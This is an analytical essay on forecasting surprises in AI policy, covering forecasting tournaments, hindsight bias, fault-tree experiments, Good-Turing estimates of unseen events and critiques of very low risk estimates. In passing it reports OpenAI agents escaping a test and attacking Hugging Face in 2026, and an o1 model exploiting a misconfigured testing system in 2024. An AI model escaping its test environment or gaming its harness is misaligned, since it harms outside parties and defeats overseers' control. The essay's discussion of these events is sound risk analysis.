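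This strict measure misses some of the pressure on companies. A business that needs export licences or federal contracts has reasons to agree to a voluntary request. The FTC can also treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has often done with privacy policies, so a company that signs the accord and then skips the audit may be taking a legal risk. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective if the government and others work with the industry. The first test is whether all six companies have auditors in place at the end of December.

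New duties for developers would have to come from Congress. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House. Their original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the election, Trahan began rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require more reporting of safety incidents, along with disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

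Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by early December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will have the votes to pass such a bill in the House in January, but they are well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Unless some Republicans join them, the bill can become law only if the president, who called the danger a hoax in September, does not veto it.

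## Which of these surprises had been foreseen

The argument from unknown unknowns holds only if planners could not have listed the developments that later mattered. This can be checked against forecasts and lists of AI dangers published before those developments.

Forecasters can miss an event by giving it too low a probability or by never asking about it. An official who sees an event listed at 2% can still decide whether to plan for it, but she can't do that if nobody asked about the event. Only the second failure supports the claim that important developments can't be listed in advance, and only if nobody anywhere had described the event.

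### Low probabilities on questions that forecasters asked

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants had given to what AI later achieved.

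| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck than one. The four outcomes are far from independent, since a general improvement in language models raises all the scores together, so the chance of all four happening lies between two limits. For the superforecasters, it would be 0.023 × 0.072 × 0.093 × 0.201, or about 1 in 32,000, if the outcomes were independent. It would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, if the least likely outcome guaranteed the rest. The same calculation for the domain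 experts gives between 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. So the superforecasters look overconfident even on the assumption more favorable to them, while the experts may have been somewhat unlucky.

The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Advice to "expect faster progress" would have improved their answers on AI and made those on climate worse.

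Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Always predicting no change can score well for years, but it will miss every policy reversal.

Some participants had noticed the warning in earlier forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, lists the arguments the teams recorded. One argument for expecting advanced AI soon was that recent progress had been faster than predicted, and one against was that people had a poor record of forecasting advanced AI. Both were fair readings of the past, which may be why neither led forecasters to change their estimates enough.

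The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025 it asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented under the post that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a model's score depends a good deal on luck, but the experts' median forecast for 2030 had still come true about five years early.

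The next example is less clear-cut. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The measure is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, which exceeded the public's forecast and covered more than 80% of the rise that experts expected by December.

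Other groups of forecasters have done better on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median respondent to a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmark scores, underestimated the revenue of AI companies and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The writer of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence took the same survey in December 2024 and was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. These forecasters were not a typical sample, because they expected human-level AI unusually soon, with a median of 2030. But their results show that not all forecasters underestimate AI, and that choosing different forecasters would have produced a different official forecast.

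The forecasters who were right about the olympiad aren't necessarily the ones to trust about larger dangers. The tournament's AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. When the Forecasting Research Institute looked at all participants, it found almost no correlation between their accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk.

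### How accuracy falls with distance in time

Policy often needs forecasts that reach more than three years ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that specialists and other educated forecasters had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and which borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

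The team used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table compares the specialists with a rule that gave every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event later happened.

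| Years ahead | Nuclear specialists | Rule for nuclear status | Border specialists | Rule for borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors would grow over time even for forecasters who kept all their skill, because more countries change in 25 years than in five. The gap between the specialists' error and the rule's is therefore a better measure of skill. On borders, the specialists' error was a third smaller than the rule's at five years but only about an eighth smaller at 25, and they did no better than the non-specialists. The nuclear specialists' error was still half the rule's at 25 years. They had useful knowledge that lasted, such as which governments had weapons programmes and felt threatened enough to finish them.

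Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of being accurate. AI moves much faster, and the forecasts in the 2022 tournament failed within three years. Forecasts about AI policy will probably be less accurate than the study's forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons.

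The study also shows a risk in choosing advisers by their record. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. If a war had broken out in that decade, their combined score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 against 0.73. A government that picks its forecasters after a quiet decade will tend to pick those who gave disasters the lowest probabilities.

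### Two lists from early 2026

A tournament can't show which questions its organisers forgot to ask, but comparing lists of dangers with the events that followed can. Two such lists came out just before the surprises of April to September 2026.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers eight kinds of risk. Four involve malicious use (AI-generated content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), two involve malfunctions (unreliability and loss of control), and two are effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

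In March, the London policy institute Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, in which Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) described the crises they thought most likely. A small group could release an engineered pathogen, or plotters could use deepfakes and cyberattacks to topple a government. Autonomous weapons could misidentify a target and start a war. AI systems that run power grids or financial markets could fail in a chain reaction, or several AI providers could fail at once. Highly capable systems could also escape human oversight and make damaging decisions. The paper uses these scenarios to argue for preparing institutions and agreements in advance.

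In the grades below, an event counts as listed only if the entry would have told an official roughly what to prepare for.

| Event in 2026 | Nearest entry | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview finds flaws in all major operating systems, April | AI agents that find software vulnerabilities | Underweighted |
| Trump's order invites developers to offer early access to models, June | None | Unlisted |
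| OpenAI's agents escape a test and attack Hugging Face, July | Loss of control | Unlisted |
| Heads of leading AI companies support a slower pace, September | None | Unlisted |
| Trump tells agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", September | None | Perhaps unconceived |

The February report had a section on cyberattacks and mentioned a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, so Mythos was a larger version of a risk already on the list. Neither list gives probabilities, so calling the risk "underweighted" is a judgment based on how officials behaved. Their emergency meeting with bankers suggests they had no plan ready.

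The break-in at Hugging Face is the hardest to grade. Both lists included loss of control, and Wilkinson and colleagues wrote of "a clear gap between assumed and actual human control". But an official who prepared for their scenario would have watched AI systems at work in finance, the armed forces and government, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a developer's own test. The February report did warn that models were getting better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them, but the risk it described was that tests would miss dangerous abilities, not that a test would itself cause harm. A more generous grader could call the break-in underweighted.

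People had already thought of the possibility of such a break-in. In September 2024, OpenAI's safety document for its o1 model described a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured part of the testing system, and used it to get the answer. A year before the break-in, a Cooperative AI Foundation report on groups of AI agents listed collusion as one of three main ways they could go wrong.

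The two political events are missing simply because both lists are about harm. Neither event was hard to imagine. Government testers already had voluntary agreements with developers, and OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that leading developers might one day need to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. A list intended to predict policy would need to cover what presidents, companies and voters might do, as well as what AI might do.

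The order on terminology may be the only event in the table that nobody had described beforehand, and it is the least important. The evidence from these six months therefore goes against the claim that important developments couldn't have been listed in advance. But the period is short, and the table covers only events that made news. A development nobody had thought of could already have happened without anyone recognising its importance.

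### Warnings in the open record

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a wider range of cases in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper published in May for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. They argue that papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning of new technologies, and that the difficulty is sorting through all this material. The Hoover Institution's summary puts it more strongly: "Warnings tend to exist in the open record well before the surprise lands."

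They give four reasons why governments are surprised anyway. An adversary may hide its intentions, as Russia did when it disguised its preparations to invade Ukraine as exercises. Analysts may see the signs and dismiss them because they assume the event won't happen. Leaders may be busy with something more urgent, or the information may be scattered among agencies that don't share it.

Their main example from AI is DeepSeek's R1 model. Its release in January 2025 shocked American policymakers, who had assumed China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers were less surprised. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the policymakers' surprise on a failure of imagination and on officials talking too rarely to researchers. American export controls had cut off China's supply of the best chips, and observers assumed better chips were the only way forward. DeepSeek instead tailored its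 software closely to the chips it had, a technique engineers had known for decades and mostly abandoned as computing power became cheap.

These explanations call for different remedies. An official who had never heard about DeepSeek's work would not have listed R1 as a possibility, and needed better contacts. A China specialist who knew about the work but ruled out success underweighted that possibility because of an assumption that needed questioning.

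DeepSeek's publications support the claim that the signs were public. The company released a preview of R1 in November 2024. In late December, its paper on V3, the model underlying R1, put the computing cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, largely because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. Much of that fear was based on the cost figure DeepSeek had published a month earlier.

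Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call this kind of failure a predictable surprise, an event that surprises people who already had all the information they needed to anticipate it (*Predictable Surprises*, 2004). Typically, leaders know that a problem exists and is getting worse, but fixing it would cost money now for an uncertain benefit later, and a small group profits from leaving things as they are. One of the book's two main cases is the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Rumsfeld used as an example of an unknown unknown. Government auditors had reported weak airport security for years, and airlines had resisted paying for improvements. In 1994 hijackers had seized a French airliner, apparently intending to crash it in Paris.

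OpenAI's break-in fits the description fairly well. The company had seen a model exploit its testing system in 2024, its agents were becoming more capable, and stricter isolation would have taken time and money. But many neglected problems fit the description and never turn into disasters. Without a count of those, an official can't use the description to decide which problem to fix first.

### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

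People who look for warnings after a disaster know what to look for. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how much difference that knowledge makes in experiments published in 1975. In the first, students read a short account of a historical event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes.

Fischhoff divided the readers of the Gurkha account into five groups of 20. He did not tell one group how the war ended. He told each of the others that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred, so three of those groups received false information. All five groups judged how likely each outcome had been, based on the evidence in the account.

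| Outcome | Average estimate without being told an ending | Average estimate after being told this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Every outcome seemed much more likely to the students who believed it had happened, even when it hadn't. Their belief also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after heavy losses.

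In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still too high. In the third, students overestimated how well others had foreseen the outcome. People in these experiments were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them, so asking an inquiry to "set aside hindsight" probably won't reduce the bias much.

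This is a serious objection to arguments from the open record, and Langan Riekhof and Lin illustrate it well with their own examples. In 1982 a scientist reported discovering prions, infectious particles without genes, which contradicted accepted biology and later forced changes in food safety. Cold fusion also contradicted accepted science and promised cheap energy, but never delivered it. They concede that a real breakthrough can be hard to distinguish from an error when first reported. An official who took every such report seriously would have planned for both prions and cold fusion.

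Suppose a ministry's AI unit sees 1,000 warnings a year, of which 5 are correct. Its skilled staff flag 4 of the 5 correct warnings and only 5% of the 995 false ones, so the minister receives about 54 flagged warnings, of which about 50 are false. After one of the predicted disasters happens, a journalist can find the memo predicting it in an afternoon, and the minister looks negligent.

Hindsight weakens some of the evidence in this section more than the rest. The tournament and panel forecasts are the least affected, because participants recorded them in advance. DeepSeek's paper and OpenAI's account of the 2024 exercise also have fixed dates, so they can't have been invented afterwards, but they were chosen with hindsight from thousands of similar documents. Researchers' statements that R1 didn't surprise them are weaker evidence if made after its release.

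The grades for the events of 2026 are open to the same objection, because anyone who grades the lists now already knows what happened. A fairer test would mix the real events with invented ones that seemed equally plausible in March 2026, and ask people who had not followed the news to look for each event on the lists. If they found the invented events as often as the real ones, the matches would reflect the lists' breadth rather than foresight. Nobody seems to have done this for AI. Until someone does, the lists are better evidence that people had imagined these dangers than that an official could have known which ones to prepare for.

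## Estimating the chance of something not on the list

Any detailed list of future developments leaves something out, so forecasters often add a last line, the catch-all, for the probability of everything they haven't named. If they give it 5% when it should get 50%, the named outcomes get too much probability, and an official who trusts the forecast will prepare too narrowly.

People usually underestimate the chance of something not on their list. Past events and past mistakes in reasoning can help to estimate it, but AI policy has little of the data this requires.

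### How forecasters decide what to give "other"

In *The “Other” Option*, a chapter for a forecasting class, Steinhardt describes a practice question that asked which NBA basketball player would score the most points per game over one week in October. He named five stars and gave "other" a 23% chance. The top scorer was Ja Morant, and neither he nor the runner-up was on Steinhardt's list. Steinhardt later worked out that he should have given "other" 60% to 70%, although one miss doesn't prove that 23% was wrong.

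The league has 30 teams, so even a list of each team's best player would have 30 names, and he had picked five. The least likely of his five was LeBron James, at 12%. If each of the other 25 players had half of James's chance, none of them would be likely to win, but their combined weight would be 25 × 6, or 150, against 77 for the five stars. That gives "other" a chance of 150/227, or 66%.

Steinhardt recommends dividing the outcomes into groups that don't overlap and leave nothing out. For the NBA, he started with the five stars, the 25 other best players and the 30 second-best players. He guessed that a star was three times as likely to come top as one of the 25, and that the second-best players would add a quarter to the total. If each star has a weight of 1, the total is (5 + 25/3) × 1.25, or 16.7. The stars' share is 5/16.7, or 30%, which leaves 70% for everyone else.

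He had made up those weights, so he checked the answer against 18 weeks of the previous season. In 8 of those weeks, or 44%, the top scorer was not one of the season's six highest scorers. A forecaster at the start of the season would have missed more often, because he wouldn't yet know which six to list.

A list works much better for predicting which film will earn the most in a given weekend. Steinhardt found about ten candidates on a forum for box office forecasts. Most forecasts gave the favourite about $25 million, the next film $12 million and the third $5 million. He couldn't imagine those figures being wrong by more than a factor of five, so he thought a probability of about 1% might be enough to cover every outcome outside the top three. Luck matters far more in basketball. A leading player's weekly total typically varies by about 30 points, and in three weeks that Steinhardt looked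 at, the winner's margin was 12, 2 and 1 points.

Like the basketball question, AI policy involves many candidates and a lot of luck, but it has no list like the league's list of 450 players. An official can still cover every possibility with broad groups such as "accidents", "new abilities" and "politics", but the broader the group, the less it helps her decide what to prepare.

Yes-or-no questions can hide missing options too. Misha Yagudin, a top-ranked forecaster who commented on the chapter, regularly asks himself whether he has forgotten a plausible option. By asking this when they forecast whether Saudi Arabia would cancel the Hajj pilgrimage because of the coronavirus, he and his colleagues thought of several compromises between holding it and cancelling it. The kingdom compromised in 2020 by holding a very small pilgrimage for people already in the country. Similarly, a forecaster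 who asked in April 2026 whether Trump would license AI models or leave them alone might have missed the voluntary scheme he chose in June.

### The fault-tree experiment

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people assign a higher probability to the catch-all category when a list gets shorter. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, and the one in the study showed why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

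The researchers asked one group of students to estimate how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Two other groups did the same with diagrams that lacked three of the branches. The instructions warned all three groups that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The researchers later repeated part of the study with professional mechanics. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results.

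| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column is based on the students who saw the full diagram. They attributed 39% of failures to starting, ignition and mischief combined, so students who never saw those three branches should have added 39 percentage points to the catch-all. They added about 6 points, or 16% of the missing probability. Most of the rest went to causes still listed, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Students whose diagram lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches moved 28% of the missing probability to the catch-all.

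The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved 41% of the missing probability to the right place. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as ordinary people. That seems harsh, because they moved more than twice as much as the students did with the same three branches missing. The exact difference isn't reliable, because the groups of mechanics were very small. Still, even the mechanics left more than half of the missing probability in the wrong place.

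In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. In policy, a short list of dangers could likewise make a technology look safer overall, as well as hiding the dangers it omits.

The experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy. The "right" share in the table is what other people said when they saw more branches, and the researchers did not compare it with garage records. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a cause's branch into two made the cause seem more important. So the full diagram influenced people's answers too, and a ministry can make cyberattacks look more likely by giving them two lines in its risk register instead of one.

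Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, found that the error came mainly from availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Causes left off the diagram are harder to think of. Ambiguity made the problem worse, since some causes fit more than one branch. For example, someone may count a loose cable under "battery" if the diagram has no ignition branch. The availability finding gives some support to Yagudin's habit, because deliberately searching for forgotten options brings more of them to mind.

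Multiplying every catch-all by a fixed number wouldn't solve the problem. In the three shortened diagrams, the catch-all should have been about two to three times as large as people made it, but the right multiple depended on how much the researchers had removed. Tripling also can't work for a forecaster who has already given "other" 40%, because the result would be 120%.

### Counting the types of surprise that happened once

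A record of past surprises lets forecasters rely less on imagination when they estimate the chance of something not on the list. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers were working on the German Enigma cipher, and Good published it in 1953. Biologists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence to find a given share of genetic variation, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

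Suppose a ministry has logged every shock to its AI policy for 20 years, and the log has 20 entries.

| Type of shock | Times it happened |
|---|---|
| A court strikes down a rule | 4 |
| A foreign government changes its rules | 3 |
| A model gains an unexpected ability | 3 |
| Someone leaks company documents | 2 |
| Eight other types | 1 each |

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next shock will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of shocks. Here it is 8/20, or 0.4.

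To see why, we can take any entry out of the log and check whether its type appears among the other 19. A court ruling would still have three others like it, but the eight one-off shocks have no match, so any of them would have been new to the ministry if it had come last. If the shocks came in random order, each of the 20 was equally likely to be last, so the chance that the last one was new is 8 in 20. The chance for the 21st is slightly lower on average because the log is one entry longer.

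In symbols, if a type has probability *p* of being the next shock, the chance that it is missing from *n* entries and then turns up next is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Summing this over all types gives the expected chance that the next shock is of a new type. The average value of the Good–Turing estimate is the same sum with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, which makes very little difference in a long log.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) states the main condition, that the entries must be independent samples from one unchanging distribution. Shocks to AI policy are not independent, because one can set off another, as when other developers admitted to breakouts after OpenAI did. The possible types of shock also change, since 15 years ago no AI agent could have broken into a company. When a technology makes new kinds of event possible, an estimate based on an old log will understate the chance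 of something new.

The same paper shows that, in the worst case, the estimate's average squared error is about 0.61 divided by the number of entries in the log. With 20 entries that is about 0.03, and its square root is 0.17, so an estimate of 40% could easily be wrong by 17 percentage points. Halving that error would take 80 entries. With very few entries the method can fail completely. The five events of 2026 graded in the previous section were all of different types, so the estimate would be 5/5, a 100% chance that the next event will be of a new type.

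The estimate can also be too low. If every type in the log happened at least twice, the estimate is zero, although something new could still happen. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no method can estimate the unseen probability reliably for every possible distribution, however long the log.

Choosing the types is a more basic problem for policy. Unlike a codebreaker, who knows when two letters are the same, a clerk has to decide whether two shocks belong to the same type. If she files the eight one-off shocks under "accidents" and "politics", four in each, no type has happened only once and the estimate is 0. If she treats every court ruling, leak and other shock as unique, the estimate is 20/20, or 1.

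She could avoid some of this by counting two shocks as the same type if one plan would have worked for both. The estimate of 0.4 would then mean a 40% chance that the next shock needs a plan that no earlier shock needed. Officials will still disagree about some cases, but they will be disagreeing about whether one plan would have been enough, which is a useful thing to discuss.

The ministry may have anticipated a shock that is new to the log. For example, it may have a plan for a two-week outage at its AI supplier even though no such outage has happened. To measure its blind spots directly, the ministry could list its expected dangers every January and record whether each later shock was on the list. If 5 of 20 shocks were not on the list, a catch-all of about 25% would be a reasonable start.

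### A constant rate of surprises

The Good–Turing estimate applies to the next shock, whenever it comes. A planner usually wants to know the chance of a surprise over a period, such as the four years a programme needs to pay for itself. If surprises arrive at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718.

The formula comes from dividing the period into *n* very short intervals. The chance of a surprise in each interval is *rt*/*n*, so the chance of no surprise in any of them is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rt*), so the chance of at least one surprise is 1 − e^(−*rt*).

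The ministry's log had one shock a year, and 40% of future shocks should be of a new type, so the expected rate of new types is about 0.4 a year. The chance of at least one new type is 33% in one year and 80% in four. The table also gives the results for lower rates.

| Average rate | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 20 years | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| One every 10 years | 10% | 33% | 63% |
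| Four every 10 years | 33% | 80% | 98% |

A rate includes failures from causes that nobody can name. Slovic and colleagues reported in 1980 that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for a new dam. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, although its builders had been certain, according to a congressional committee, that they had solved its problems. The 1 in 300 rate would have been a better guide than their confidence, because it includes dams that failed for reasons their engineers had missed.

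There were enough dams to count, but a government may have seen only two or three comparable surprises. Two in ten years would give an estimated rate of 0.2 a year and a 55% chance of at least one in the next four. But the usual 95% confidence interval for a count of two is about 0.24 to 7.2, so the four-year chance could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. Ten years without a surprise wouldn't be much more informative. At a true rate of 0.3 a year, that would still happen 5% of the time (e⁻³), so it doesn't rule out a 70% chance of at least one surprise in the next four years.

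The rate of policy reversals can't be estimated from the recent American record. The only reversal by the strict measure came on the first day of Trump's term, so the count over about two years is one if it includes that day and zero if it starts the day after.

The rate may also change. Suppose it starts at one surprise every ten years and doubles each year, as it might if AI agents spread quickly. The expected number over four years is then about 2.2 instead of 0.4, and the chance of at least one rises from 33% to 89%. Clustering lowers the chance of at least one. If surprises still average one every ten years but always arrive in pairs, a pair arrives only once every 20 years on average. The chance of any in four years then falls from 33% to 18%, so a government would have more quiet periods, and its crises would be worse.

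A count of surprises also leaves out their direction. Forecasters sometimes add time to their predictions to allow for unknown unknowns, on the assumption that surprises cause delay. In an online discussion of AI forecasts, the commenter davidconrad wrote that, in his experience, most surprises in civil engineering and consumer products had slowed progress. But he thought that surprises in computer chips and solar panels had been evenly balanced or had even sped up progress. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament also erred in both directions. Someone who knows only that a surprise is likely should widen the forecast in both directions rather than shift it one way.

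A count also leaves out the size of each event. The order telling agencies to say "Super Intelligence" and the attack on Hugging Face would each add one to a log of 2026. A ministry could count large shocks separately, but that count would have even fewer entries. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the Good–Turing estimate covers the total probability of everything unseen, and can't be used to work out the chance of any particular unseen event.

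### When the argument for a low risk is wrong

Some official estimates of risk are extremely low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such numbers are usually too low to believe, because the expert who calculated them may have made a mistake. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the expert's argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

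The expert's report gives only P(X | A), the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound. The formula also requires the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of the disaster if it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. The reader's overall estimate is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. This is about a hundred times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

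Ord and colleagues look for evidence on how often arguments are flawed. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic, and studies of hospital drug charts imply that 1% to 2% of doses are wrong, even though staff know a mistake could kill someone.

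They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, since each can fail separately:

- In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it lost heat. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, so his theory left out a source of heat.
- The designers of Castle Bravo understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction.
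- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 95% and the calculations 98%, the whole argument has a 92% chance of being sound (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98). Those figures are invented, but they show how an argument can be fairly weak even if each part looks strong.

Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A paper that formed a key part of the safety report put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the claimed risk.

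The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied on the Moon, the stars and the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. This supports Ord and colleagues' point that experts easily miss flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion.

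The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is therefore both the most important number in the formula and the hardest to estimate. The table keeps the claimed risk at one in a million and the chance of a flaw at 1%.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

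Ord and colleagues admit that for a collider we have very little idea what this number is. They agree that a flaw could, in general, make the disaster less likely as well as more likely, but when the claimed risk is extremely low, almost any other value would be higher. This argument is persuasive when the claimed risk is one in a billion, but much less so when it is one in fifty.

Another objection is that the formula could rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. This works for pencils because nobody has a plausible mechanism for either disaster, but it works less well for AI, where people have described mechanisms for harm both from going ahead and from waiting.

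The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument. In their example, a report's estimate is one in a billion and their method gives one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

A lower probability estimate isn't always a more careful one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recalls a talk in which a physicist gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a disastrous black hole. No one has a record of accuracy to support such a figure. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of at least a million to one, they were wrong 10% of the time. Physicists checking each other's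 calculations should do far better, but not by dozens of orders of magnitude.

Most published estimates of AI disaster are not tiny, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, so the correction often matters little. If the tournament experts' estimate of a 3% risk of extinction had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk were 1% if it was, the corrected estimate would be 2.98%. The correction is more useful for narrow assurances, such as a developer's claim that an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving its test environment. That claim depends on the isolation working as designed, and OpenAI's isolation failed to do so in July 2026.

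The formula can also help with policy forecasts, where the chance of a flaw is much larger. Suppose an adviser says that a rule has a 1% chance of reversal this year, because repeal would need a vote in parliament. She may have missed another route. For example, a minister might suspend the rule, as Merkel did with the extension for German reactors. If there is a 10% chance that she has missed one, and a 50% chance of reversal in that case, the overall chance is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 6%, six times her estimate.

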